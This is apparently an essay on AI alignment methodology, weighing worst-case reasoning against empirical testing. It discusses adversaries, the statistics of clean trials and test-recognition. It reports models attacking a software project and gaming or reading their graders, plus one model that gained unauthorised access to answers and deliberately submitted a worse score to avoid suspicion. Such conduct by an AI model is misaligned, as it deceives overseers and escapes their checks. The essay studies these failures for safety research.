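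The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, was newer and didn't attack in these replays. It also wrote more often that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that write this generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement over earlier Claude models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from recognizing the test.

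A made-up example shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose an old model and a new one both attack in 40% of runs when they don't notice a test, and never when they do. The old model notices 10% of the time and the new one 90% of the time. The measured attack rate falls from 36% to 4%, although the two models would behave identically if neither suspected a test. Counting only the runs in which the model didn't mention being tested would give 40% for both. But that works only if models always write down their suspicions, and if the runs in which they notice nothing are otherwise similar.

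Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 often justified going ahead by claiming that the maintainer wasn't real. It argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though plenty of human programmers use such files. A model that behaves badly because it thinks nothing is real might behave well outside a test, if it could tell the difference. In July it didn't tell the difference, and perhaps couldn't. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

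The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour. For the models they included, the replays are good evidence about behaviour during a long cyberattack with some safeguards switched off, but much weaker evidence about everyday use. In a simulated version of a separate incident, Anthropic found that two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates it considered concerning.

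### What reasoning found and what experiments found

Reasoning alone uncovered the mistake in the prover-estimator theorem. An experiment could easily have missed it, since a protocol can work well on every question tried even if the theorem about it is false. Reasoning also uncovered the weakness behind obfuscated arguments, before the physics debates showed it in practice. But a researcher who knew only the theory could have hoped that such arguments were rare, or that a sensible judge would spot them, until debates between people made that hope look doubtful.

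Similarly, anyone could have guessed that the injury classifier would still make mistakes after adversarial training. It was harder to guess that the contractors would need only 26 minutes to find one, or that they would miss more blatant failures that the researchers could find.

Other results would have been hard to predict. A tool for making models more honest could plausibly help an auditor or distract it. Only running the audits showed that the tool misled this auditor on these models, and a more capable auditor might not be so easily distracted.

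Mythos 5 fits the usual failure stories least well. In the story about the diamond in the vault, an AI system has information that something is wrong but gives people a reassuring answer. When its summary contained enough detail, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly if the researchers asked, but attacked anyway if they let it continue. A method that made its answers perfectly honest would have prevented the attack only if someone had asked first.

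## Who the adversary is in an alignment proposal

Each of the image defenses failed because somebody searched for an input that would make the model fail. Mythos 5, by contrast, attacked a software project without anyone tricking it into doing so. The history of the image defenses is a guide to alignment proposals only where something will search for failures in the same way.

The adversary could be a hostile user, an optimization process that exploits errors in its objective, or the trained model itself, if it has aims of its own. Failures can also come from chance or changed conditions, without an adversary.

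| Source of failure | What it knows | How hard it searches | Does it move after the defense is fixed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile user | Published methods and the model's answers, sometimes its weights | From one try to many thousands | Yes | A jailbreak |
| Optimization process | Usually only the scores it receives | Simple steps, repeated a huge number of times | Yes, for as long as it runs | A robot learns to look as if it is holding an object |
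| Model with its own aims | Whatever it learned in training, perhaps including how people test models | As hard as its abilities and computing power allow | Yes | A model hides a problem from an auditor |
| Chance or changed conditions | Nothing | Not at all, but it gets a very large number of draws | It can change, but not in response to the defense | Fog on a camera |

An optimization process can find the errors in its objective even though it has no intentions. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the result specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student who gets the right answers by copying someone else's homework. The research nonprofit FAR AI gives examples in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). A system trained on human feedback learned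 to appear to grasp an object without grasping it, and reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings, have given high scores to gibberish.

Training stops exploiting a grader when the training run ends, but planning continues to exploit it afterward. A system like SmartVault, which picks the plan with the best predicted footage, runs a new search every time someone uses it.

A model with its own aims might know much more than a training algorithm. It could have read about common evaluation methods and might recognize when it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic documented in a Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".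 It is hard to know whether this came from a lasting aim or from a habit that training had rewarded.

Such a model's one big handicap is that it can't practise against a check it meets only once. Developers can remove this handicap by accident. FAR AI expects that a company whose expensive new system fails a check will adjust the training and try again. Suppose each adjusted version is still dangerous but has an independent 10% chance of passing. After ten versions, there is a 65% chance that at least one has passed.

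### Carlini's argument from attackers to chance

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argues that attackers are a good way to estimate the true worst case, which gives alignment researchers a reason to study them beyond expecting to be attacked. If someone trying to cause a failure can't do it, then it won't happen by chance either, because the attacker could have used anything that would have caused it by chance. He applies this to the worry that a model might happen to discover how to deceive its user. He says that if people can't make that happen on purpose, it won't happen.

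We can write the argument as an inequality. Let $S$ be the set of situations an attacker can create and $D$ the distribution of situations in ordinary use. If every situation in $D$ is also in $S$, then

$$P_{s\sim D}(\text{failure in } s)\;\le\;\max_{s\in S}\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure in } s\}$$

If the right-hand side is 0, no situation in $S$ causes a failure, so the left-hand side is 0 too. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the right-hand side is 0. The rate of accidental failures and the attack's result are both at most the true maximum, so either could be the larger of the two.

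The game of Go shows that skilled attackers can fail to find a serious weakness that exists. Programs such as KataGo and Leela Zero play far better than people do, and professional players who tried their best almost never beat them. Researchers at FAR AI then trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. The adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play. Once the researchers understood the adversary's strategy, a Go player on their team needed only a few games of practice to beat Leela Zero frequently.

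Carlini's argument depends on having a strong attacker. He said he could find out in two days whether an image defense works, but he didn't think anyone in the world knew how to do the same for a language model. Researchers have since developed stronger adaptive attacks, but the results still vary a lot with the choice of attacker.

### A thousand attempts and a billion uses

A fairly good attacker can miss a failure that ordinary use will trigger, because ordinary use involves so many more tries. Suppose a model fails once in every ten million ordinary uses. A billion uses will produce about 100 failures. If testers make a thousand attempts, each a thousand times as likely to cause the failure as an ordinary use, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing it even once.

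Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate such risks before they appear. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still have a small chance of answering it. Jones and colleagues estimated this chance for each prompt and looked at how the highest values rose as they added prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. They found that, roughly,

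$$-\log Q(n)= c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they fitted to the ten most dangerous prompts in a small sample.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one in a million ($10^{-6}$) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. Someone who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

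Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method worked across at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but going from a thousand attempts to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. It also relies on the later prompts coming from the same source as the earlier ones. The results support the claim that small tests miss rare failures, but nobody has shown that the method can forecast as far as a billion uses.

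Changed conditions challenge a different assumption in Carlini's argument, that the attacker could have created every situation that comes up in ordinary use. Fog changes the pixels in a photograph by far more than 8/255, so an attacker held to that limit never tests anything like it. An attacker with no pixel limit could try fog, but some conditions are hard for any tester to produce. In the SmartVault story, the most important camera tampering relies on physics that no person knows.

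Carlini's example of deception has a further problem, because a model might not discover deception by chance. If people give higher ratings to some false answers, training will push the model towards them. A model that is looking for a way around its overseers may also search better than the people who tested it. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation organization METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. Carlini's inequality can't rule out either kind of search, since neither is a random draw from ordinary use.

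### Attacks that would never happen by accident

A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but the failure may never happen unless someone causes it. For example, some jailbreaks add a 20-token suffix that looks like nonsense. If a model has 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of that length. Even if $10^{60}$ of them worked, a random one would have a $10^{-40}$ chance of working, so a billion random tries would almost certainly all fail.

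A jailbreak in plain language could be much more likely to happen by accident. A novelist might ask for a scene in which a character explains how to make a poison, and the model might provide a real recipe even though nobody was trying to trick it. To learn what an attack implies about ordinary use, we need to know how close it is to what people normally type.

Who the adversary is affects which problems are worth working on. Carlini advised alignment researchers to make sure the whole problem of adversarial examples isn't part of the problem they choose, because "if it is, you're going to lose". A proposal that fails only on nonsense suffixes may be good enough for a system that no hostile user can reach, but keeping hostile users away won't help if training can find the same errors.

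### Helpers that the main system could exploit

Many alignment proposals use one AI system, which FAR AI calls the helper, to train or check another, which it calls the main system. FAR AI assesses whether the main system would be able to exploit the helper's mistakes and whether it would have an incentive to. FAR AI describes its ratings, shown below, as subjective.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
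|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. When the reward comes from a helper, fooling the helper can earn a high reward, so FAR AI rates the incentive to fool it as high. Scalable oversight gives human judges help from AI systems, which may stop the main system from tricking the judges, but the main system can still look for answers that trick both the judges and their AI assistants.

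Imitation learning has the same rating for ability as reinforcement learning, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the incentive. Training rewards the system only for matching examples of what people did, so an unusual answer that would fool a grader earns nothing. The drawback is that the system ends up at about human level. Iterated distillation and amplification tries to get past that level by letting an imitator ask copies of itself questions, then training a new model on the results. The imitator knows a lot about its own weaknesses, which explains the high rating for ability, but it has a reason to avoid questions that would make its copies fail.

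The main system's ability to defeat an auditing tool is rated low because it may know little about the tool and can't practise against it. Its incentive to do so is only medium as long as nobody trains on the tool's results. Even then, there is some pressure towards defeating the tool if developers use the results to decide which training runs to continue.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR AI also gives subjective odds of 20% that the underlying problem of robustness will be solved before transformative AI, 45% that it will be solved afterwards and 35% that it never will be. FAR AI would count the problem as solved once attackers could no longer exploit systems to cause a catastrophe in practice, even if the systems still made small mistakes.

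A commenter objected that reinforcement learning from human feedback can tolerate a flawed helper. The reward model only has to be right about the answers the main system currently gives, not every possible answer. When an answer gets too high a score during training, people see it, label it as bad and update the reward model. Developers also usually penalize the main system for moving too far from the model it started as, which limits the search for high-scoring answers. On this view, a weak reward model mostly means people have to provide more labels.

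People might have to provide far too many corrections. Adversarial training also works by finding and correcting mistakes, and models trained that way are still vulnerable. People would also have to recognize bad answers to correct them, which is the ability that scalable oversight was supposed to provide.

### Later evidence on the incentive

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied how reinforcement learning affects a model's behaviour towards its grader. This is hard to observe, because a model that wants to help and a model that wants a high score act the same way whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Telling the model that its grader prefers something else doesn't solve the problem, since the model may suspect a test and respond accordingly.

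Instead, they changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it, each on thousands of made-up documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other read the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, and never how AI models behave, so that the copies would have no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

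| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model came from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents set users against the leadership and didn't mention the grader, the model's choices changed much less during training.

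To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a particular party and tested whether the method could identify that party. On short programming tasks, the method was right each time. They also tested an open-weight model that had been trained to cheat on coding tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

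These results support FAR AI's high rating for the incentive in reinforcement learning, although the graders in the documents were automatic code checkers and FAR AI had a learned reward model in mind. They don't cover its ratings for ability or its low rating for the incentive in imitation learning. The main trend also comes from a single training run, and the researchers couldn't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader.

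Following a grader's preferences is different from actively looking for its mistakes, and the o3 run provides some evidence of the second as well. On tasks designed to bring out this behaviour, versions of the model searched for or read the grader itself in up to a third of runs.

### Designs with no grader to fool

In a series of essays in 2022, Alex Turner argued that much of this trouble comes from a bad design. Suppose a mother wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve him, so he works less and spends more time near the gym. As he gets smarter, he finds bigger errors in her ratings, while the first child keeps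 working.

Turner says an AI system built to find the highest-rated plan is like the second child. Suppose one plan in a million contains an argument that would completely fool the grader. A system that considers three random plans will almost certainly not find one, but a system that considers ten million almost certainly will, and it will choose that plan because nothing else scores as high. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand systems as intelligent as those it has to grade.

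Turner's alternative is a system that cares about the thing itself, such as diamonds. It would have no reason to look for plans that fool it into expecting diamonds, because those plans produce fewer diamonds. It could still make mistakes, but it would try to avoid them. He doesn't object to using a grader's rewards in training to teach the system to care about diamonds.

Rohin Shah replied that the same errors can arise during training. If the system holds a picture of a diamond in front of the camera and the trainer rewards it by mistake, it may learn to value pictures of diamonds. The mother could end up with a child who values difficult work for its own sake, takes increasingly hard courses, and gets worse grades as a result. Shah also thought that considering only three plans doesn't make a system safe, because something has to generate those plans and they won't be random.

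Turner answered that values don't have to be exactly right. One person might love white diamonds and another pink ones, but both would make diamonds. Shah worried about larger errors. A system that had learned to value pretty, transparent rocks might make diamonds in training and later fill the universe with quartz.

Turner's design would remove an important adversary, the system's own planning. The grader would no longer have to withstand every plan that a much smarter system might think of. But it would still have to withstand training, since an error during training could give the system the wrong values. Withstanding training is probably easier, because training is a cruder search and people can inspect what it finds.

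It also matters whether the values a system learns early survive the rest of training. In the o3 run, the model became much more sensitive to the grader's preferences as training continued. Turner claimed only that this didn't have to happen, and one run without safety training doesn't refute that. But developers who want to use his design would need a way to check that it hasn't happened to their system.

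### Is training an opponent?

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objects more broadly to importing ideas from computer security. His *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) responds to Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk who thinks alignment researchers need a security mindset.

Pope points out that machine learning systems tolerate changes that would ruin a secure system. Swapping two nearby layers of a language model does little damage, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol can make it useless. Larger models also tend to be more robust. FAR AI agrees that capability often improves robustness, but KataGo shows that even superhuman ability doesn't guarantee it.

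Pope's main argument is that training involves no intelligent adversary trying to defeat the developers. If a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will switch to the other 1%, and soon it will block almost nothing. But if an alignment method produces a system with good values 99% of the time, gradient descent won't adapt to make the method less effective. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

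He also thinks that a system can have good values without being perfectly robust. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone is bad. People try to stay out of such situations, and an AI system with good values would try to avoid inputs that might corrupt it. Clever users can jailbreak ChatGPT, but it doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards its own jailbreaks.

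Pope is right that a fixed training method doesn't adapt the way an attacker does. Still, a method that produces good values 99% of the time may not be reliable enough. If developers use it for 100 systems and the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one system will have bad values. How much that matters depends on what the system can do. Pope accepts that hostile users are already adversaries and that a badly misaligned AI system would be one too.

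In a discussion of *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a commenter suggested that security differs from ordinary engineering in whether the system is "thinking back". Pope replied that training doesn't think back. The commenter agreed that training is neutral, but described it as a search for any program that scores well on the objective and the data, so developers have to consider what else the search could find. They can do this without imagining that training is malicious. In the grasping example, the robot learned to only appear to hold the object because that raised its score.

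Pope had also joked about a parenting book on how to provably give children the exact goals their parents intend. The commenter suggested he look into childproofing. Parents who lock up the bleach search the house for everything that could go wrong, even though they don't think their toddler is an enemy.

By the end, Pope and the commenter agreed that training isn't an adversary and that a misaligned AI system would be one. The commenter suspected that they still disagreed about how many of the possible combinations of objective and training data would produce such a system. Pope wants researchers to choose combinations that don't, so that they never have to defend against a hostile AI.

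## When to demand the worst case and when testing is enough

Pope would be fairly happy with a method that gives AI systems good values 99% of the time. Christiano would reject it if anyone could describe a plausible way for the other 1% to end in serious misalignment. Both have reasonable arguments, and the better standard depends on the system and the job.

### The argument for the worst case

Christiano, other alignment researchers and writers on computer security give different reasons for demanding that a proposal survive the worst case. Together they make roughly this argument:

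1. Nobody knows what future AI systems will be like, so a method shouldn't depend on guesses about them.
2. Something may search for the method's flaws, so even a very rare flaw can matter.
3. Some failures can't be undone, so developers may not get to learn from them.
4. Looking for worst cases on paper is fast and fairly simple.
5. Researchers should therefore keep looking until they have a method for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story.

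In *My research methodology*, Christiano hopes for a method that works no matter what neural networks learn or how they change as they grow. The alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), compares this to cryptography. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, although they know this is usually false. A code that works under that assumption also works when nobody is reading. The objection is that a pessimistic assumption can rule out the fact that makes a problem easy. Shlegeris mentions researchers who design a kind of adversarial training on the assumption that they can't look inside the model at all. They don't believe this, but they want an alternative in case the tools for looking inside fail. If those tools work well, the researchers will have solved a harder problem than they needed to.

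The point about searching comes from what security experts call the security mindset. Bruce Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008) describes opening a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he gave.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that imagining attacks is only the easier half of the skill. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will steal the password file, so they encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. A programmer with a security mindset stores only a scrambled version of each password, which can confirm the password but can't practically be turned back into it, so the system's safety no longer depends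 on keeping the file secret. Yudkowsky would treat AI the same way, by having a system stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval rather than assuming that it can't improve dangerously fast overnight.

Shlegeris thinks alignment researchers often confuse situations where something is searching for a flaw with situations where nothing is. If a safety method closes 990 of 1,000 loopholes, a misaligned AI system looking for one still has ten to choose from, so the method hasn't achieved much. But like Pope, he points out that training isn't aimed at producing a misaligned system, so in training it matters how common such systems are.

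A commenter on Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article that applies security thinking to AI, argued that it is sensible to assume a system told to maximize something will do so very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive training run may produce a malicious superintelligence. Someone defending the article replied by pointing to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who mostly want other things. Evolution is good evidence that selecting for one goal can produce minds with other goals, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

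As an example of a failure that can't be undone, Arbital describes a space probe whose software would crash if all the planets lined up. NASA would fix the bug even if they wouldn't line up during the mission, because the crash shows a flaw in the design and nobody can repair the probe after launch. The makers of a word processor could reasonably wait for a customer to complain about a bug. The same commenter objected that many approaches to controlling AI will fail for ordinary reasons, such as making a system 100 times as expensive to run, and that extra caution about exotic flaws leaves researchers less time for these problems. The commenter preferred to find some approaches that could work at all and become stricter later.

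Working on paper is attractive because one failure story is often enough to reject a method. The worst case is also easy to think about. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* called it the second-simplest assumption, after assuming that the problem never comes up. But a reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that showing a method works means ruling out every plausible failure story, which might require understanding how real systems behave. The reader also worried that solutions could work in toy cases and fail in practice. Christiano replied that proposals were still failing in toy cases, so researchers could keep making quick progress for a while.

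Some reasons for thinking about the worst case have nothing to do with whether to accept a method. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong might still study scenarios where the chance is closer to 50%, because extra work is most likely to change the outcome there. This is a good reason to work on a hard problem, but not to keep a safe product off the market.

### The argument for testing

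The case for judging proposals by experiment has its own premises, and each has an obvious objection.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Real systems keep surprising theorists | Results from today's systems may not hold for more capable ones |
| An impossible standard rejects useful methods | A useful method can still fail in the one case that matters most |
| People can correct failures that they can see and undo | Some failures are hidden or permanent |

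If the premises hold, developers should use whatever works best in experiments and fix problems as they appear.

An impossible standard that gives no partial credit would rule out useful methods. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is extremely hard in the worst case, as far as anyone knows, but delivery companies still plan good routes every day. Similarly, an adversarially trained image classifier that fails on half of all attacked photos is much better than one that fails on all of them, but such a standard would reject both.

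Christiano agrees with much of this. He saw about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, and concluded that nobody should wait for the theory. He also saw a reasonable chance that experiments would turn up problems nobody had considered, or facts that make alignment easier.

Even a method that looks good in theory would depend on things people have to measure. A theorist might show that it uses only a limited amount of extra resources, but developers need to know whether that means 1.01 times the usual amount or 101 times.

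He described how he would test such a method before using it anywhere a failure could be catastrophic. Testers would give it hostile inputs and change the training in ways that seemed as harmful as possible while keeping the assumptions of the safety argument true. If the method still failed, the argument would be flawed. Tests like these can check a worst-case argument, so researchers don't have to choose between the two.

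### What 10,000 clean trials show

Suppose testers run a system 10,000 times on independent, randomly chosen inputs, and it never fails. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-10{,}000\,p}$$

The chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 trials falls to 5% when the failure rate $p$ is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, that chance would be below 5%, so testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about $3/n$ for $n$ trials without a failure.

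In ten million uses, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 3,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. The testers would need about 30 million clean trials to lower the limit to one expected failure in ten million uses.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often systems with different failure rates would pass such tests. The column for 520 trials matches the size of AdvBench, a well-known collection of harmful requests.

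| True failure rate | Failures in ten million uses | Chance of passing 520 trials | Chance of passing 10,000 trials | Chance of passing 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 59.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur argues that small tests are useful as long as people are clear about what they show. Finding no failures in 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

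The number of trials should also depend on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to fail at some rate $p$, which would be too high, or at half that rate, which would be acceptable. Releasing the worse model would be 100 times as costly as needlessly delaying the better one. The regulator should then release the model after $n$ clean trials only if

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}\le\frac{1}{100}$$

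That takes 915 clean trials if $p$ is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, but testers often write many versions of the same prompt. Suppose the 10,000 prompts come from 400 templates with 25 versions each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard approximation, the 10,000 prompts then give only as much information as about 2,900 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 failures in ten million uses.

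Running each prompt only a few times can also miss failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no failures in three tries. Three tries without a failure are weak evidence about any particular prompt, because one that fails a fifth of the time has a 51% chance of passing all three.

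The count also depends on what testers call a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that the model GPT-OSS answered with gibberish 6.10% of the time. Counting those answers as failures adds 610,000 failures to the forecast for ten million similar uses.

### When the bound stops applying

Suppose that one input in a million makes a system fail. Ten thousand random trials have a 99% chance of missing every such input, and the limit of 3 in 10,000 is correct for random inputs. But the trials only measure how common the bad inputs are. An attacker who finds one can use it every time, so the failure rate on the attacker's inputs is 100%, however rare the bad inputs are. The same goes for a planning system that searches for actions its grader wrongly approves.

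Even without an attacker, real inputs may differ from test inputs. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user questions. The test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. They may still be good tests of misuse, because the real questions came from ordinary conversations and genuine attacks might look more like the test prompts.

We also learn less from testing a system that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of them. Only about 100 of the 10,000 trials then show how it behaves when it doesn't, and the upper limit on its failure rate in that case rises from 0.03% to about 3%, or up to 300,000 failures in ten million uses. If it recognizes every test, the trials set no limit at all. In practice nobody knows what share of tests the system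 recognizes, so nobody can correct the limit to account for it.

Testers can do better by searching for failures themselves, but they have to count trials differently. When an expert tries 100 prompts, basing each on the last answer, Kaur counts them as one trial. Suppose such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The result would be much weaker evidence if the campaign also succeeded against most acceptable models. If it succeeded against 85% of them, a failure would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

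### From naive confidence to the security mindset

Most disagreements about standards fit on Kokotajlo's five-step scale, which runs from naive through typical case, worst case and ordinary paranoia to security mindset. A naive researcher needs only a story about how a method works, while one with a security mindset also wants an explicit argument that it won't fail.

Kokotajlo expected many AI companies to be naive in practice. He expected the better ones, those with large and respected safety teams, to consider the typical case. Ten thousand trials without a failure could satisfy someone who asks only about the typical case, but not Christiano, because a plausible failure might involve something the trials didn't include.

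Christiano thought the security mindset was a further stage of the same work. Researchers might reach it by asking why they could no longer come up with failure stories. He expected experiments to increasingly replace theory as they went further in that direction.

An explicit safety argument is only as good as its premises. *Security mindset*, an essay that discusses Yudkowsky's dialogue, recommends using as few assumptions as possible and being very sure of each. If an argument depends on 20 independent assumptions that are each 95% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is about 36%.

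### What should decide the standard

Whether testing is enough should depend heavily on how hard something will search for flaws, because a search can make a rare failure common. The search could come from hostile users, an optimization process or a model with its own aims. Testers need to search at least as hard as any of these before their failure to find a flaw is much evidence of safety.

It also matters whether people can undo the damage. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano described a future with 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems at about human level. If people decided that handing over so much work had been a mistake, they might have no other efficient way to get it done. The AI systems might also be able to stop people from taking the work back. Developers can't plan to let that kind of failure happen once and then learn from it.

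People can correct only the failures they notice, so a visible problem can be much less serious than a hidden one, even when it is more common. If a test allows for 3,000 failures but developers fix the flaw after the first 20 reports, most of the 3,000 will never happen, whereas all of them might if nobody notices. Christiano compared one bad future to being a very rich person who gives orders that never seem to lead to anything, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to blame.

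A worst-case standard also needs agreement on which cases count. For photographs, researchers settled on limits such as 8/255 on how much an attacker may change each pixel value, but they have no agreed limit for prompts and no formal definition of harm. If nobody can say what counts as an attack or a failure, someone trying to break a proposal can always suggest a stranger case, and no proposal will pass.

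Finally, a guarantee may make a system too limited or too expensive. With CaMeL's guarantee, an agent completed slightly fewer tasks, which many users would accept. But if a safe system cost 100 times as much as an unsafe one, most people would probably use the unsafe one, and the guarantee would protect very few people. How much performance or money is worth giving up for a guarantee depends on how bad a failure would be.

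Testing is probably enough when nothing will search for failures harder than the testers did, and people will notice failures and be able to undo them. If something is searching for failures and exploiting even one would be irreversible, a proposal should have to survive the worst case within a stated threat model. When nobody can state the threat model, or a worst-case guarantee is impractical, developers have to limit what the system can do, not use it for the task, or openly accept the risk.

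### Three proposals

The table applies these factors to three proposals.

| Factor | Reducing flattery in a chatbot | Blocking help with weapons | Trusting a highly capable model to do alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search pressure | Training may reward flattery, but there is usually no attacker | Hostile users adapt to each defense | Possibly very high, if the model has its own aims |
| Undoing a failure | Usually possible | Impossible once someone has used the weapon | Perhaps impossible if later AI systems depend on the work |
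| Noticing a failure | Easy for testers, harder for users | Difficult when each question looks innocent | Difficult if the model understands the work better than people do |
| Bounding the threat model | Fairly easy | Possible only in part | Nobody knows how |
| Cost of a guarantee | More than it is worth | Probably includes refusing a lot of legitimate science | Unknown, since nobody can provide one |
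| Suggested standard | Testing | Worst case, checked with adaptive attacks | Worst case, or a more limited job |

Flattery is a good subject for testing. Developers can ask a chatbot the same question with and without a user's mistaken opinion, and count how often the opinion changes the answer. If a new training method halves the rate from 20% to 10%, about 155 questions per version give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 per version. It would make little sense to reject the method because somebody could invent a conversation in which the chatbot still flatters the user.

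Someone with a security mindset could object that flattery is a symptom of a deeper problem. If a chatbot flatters people because it has learned to please whoever grades it, training it on the cases that testers measure might leave that habit in place. A developer can accept this and still release the improved chatbot, but a low flattery score would then be weak evidence that the same method is safe for a more powerful system. In a few cases the harm is also permanent, such as when a patient stops taking a medicine because the chatbot agreed with them.

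Blocking help with weapons is harder. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in 1,000, someone who asks 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting it at least once. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who didn't adapt and found that the combined risk from many prompts could be high even when no single prompt worked often. Developers therefore need to test with people and programs that know the defense and keep trying.

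Taken literally, a worst-case standard might prevent companies from releasing any capable language model, because no known defense stops every attack. Opponents of applying it that way can argue that most users who want to cause harm aren't very persistent, and that several imperfect safeguards will stop many of them. Supporters can answer that a single persistent user might be enough if the model helps that user build a weapon that could kill millions. The two sides disagree partly about how many such users there are and how much a model adds to what those users could find or work out anyway. It seems reasonable to apply the strictest standard to the small group of answers that could lead to mass deaths, and to accept measured failure rates for less serious misuse.

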